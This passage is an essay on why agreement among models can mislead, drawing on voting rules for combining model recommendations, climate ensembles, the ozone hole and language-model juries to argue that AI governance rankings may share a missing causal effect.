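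If rankings are more reliable than numbers, it may make sense to combine the rankings directly. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) treats each model as a voter. In its example, four models predict outcomes of 0, 200, 10 and 20, and any outcome below 25 favours the first of two actions. Three models favour that action, but the average is 57.5, which favours the other. Voting stops one extreme model from deciding the result. In two real sets of models, 37 for Ebola and four for foot-and-mouth disease, every voting rule tested chose the same control measure as averaging. For AI risk, outvoting the extreme model could be a mistake, because it may be the only one that includes a path to catastrophe.

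Agreement between models, like agreement between experts, is weak evidence if they share their errors. Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that an average of several climate models should be more accurate than the individual models to the extent that their errors are independent. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found that climate researchers had given little attention to whether the errors were independent. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) separates the differences between models from the errors common to all of them, which adding more models can't reduce.

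Suppose the models share an error with a standard deviation of 5 incidents, and each model also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 20 models then has a standard error of about 5.5, but an analyst who looked only at the spread between the models would calculate 2.2.

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement between models is evidence. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) counts Nancy Cartwright and James Woodward among the sceptics and Michael Weisberg among the defenders. Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* considered several arguments for trusting agreement and concluded that none justified trusting it in the climate models of the time. Corey Dethier replies that the problem is relying on agreement, and that there should be better ways to learn from the same models. One way might be to compare a model that includes a disputed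 arrow with one that doesn't.

A ranking of governance levers can be wrong if every model behind it omits the same effect. Suppose three models estimate how many of 100 incidents a strict testing law and a liability rule would each prevent. None of them includes an arrow for developers moving abroad to escape the testing law, and these moves cause 20 extra incidents.

| Model | Liability rule | Testing law, as modelled | Testing law, with relocation |
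|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 12 | −8 |
| C | 10 | 24 | 4 |

The testing law ranks first in all three models, although their estimates for it differ by more than a factor of three. Adding the missing arrow moves it to second in all three. Twenty more models without that arrow would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Something similar happened with the ozone layer. In 1982 an official American assessment predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent. Two years later, British researchers detected a 40 percent loss over Antarctica in spring, which the established theories couldn't explain. Solomon (1999) reports that ozone about 40 kilometres up had fallen by roughly 10 percent, as predicted. The Antarctic hole came from chlorine reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds, which the theories had left out. NOAA's *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion* reports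 that even in the 1991 assessment, only three of the models included these clouds, and only incompletely. Finding the missing arrow strengthened the case for restricting the chemicals responsible, so the earlier models had underestimated the danger but still supported the right policy. An arrow missing from the diagram for a testing law could just as easily weaken the case for that law.

Using AI systems to build the diagrams doesn't remove the problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models from different families gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 difficult science questions. Two of these were marking errors, but in the other four the models made the same mistaken assumption. Teams that ask different language models for a diagram of AI governance could likewise get diagrams that are all missing the same arrow.

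Before adopting a testing law, a government could look for missing arrows by paying one team to find ways the law might increase misaligned behaviour and asking the other teams to add the most plausible ones to their models. If the law still ranked first, the agreement between the models would be better evidence than before, because they would now include effects that could have lowered the law's rank.
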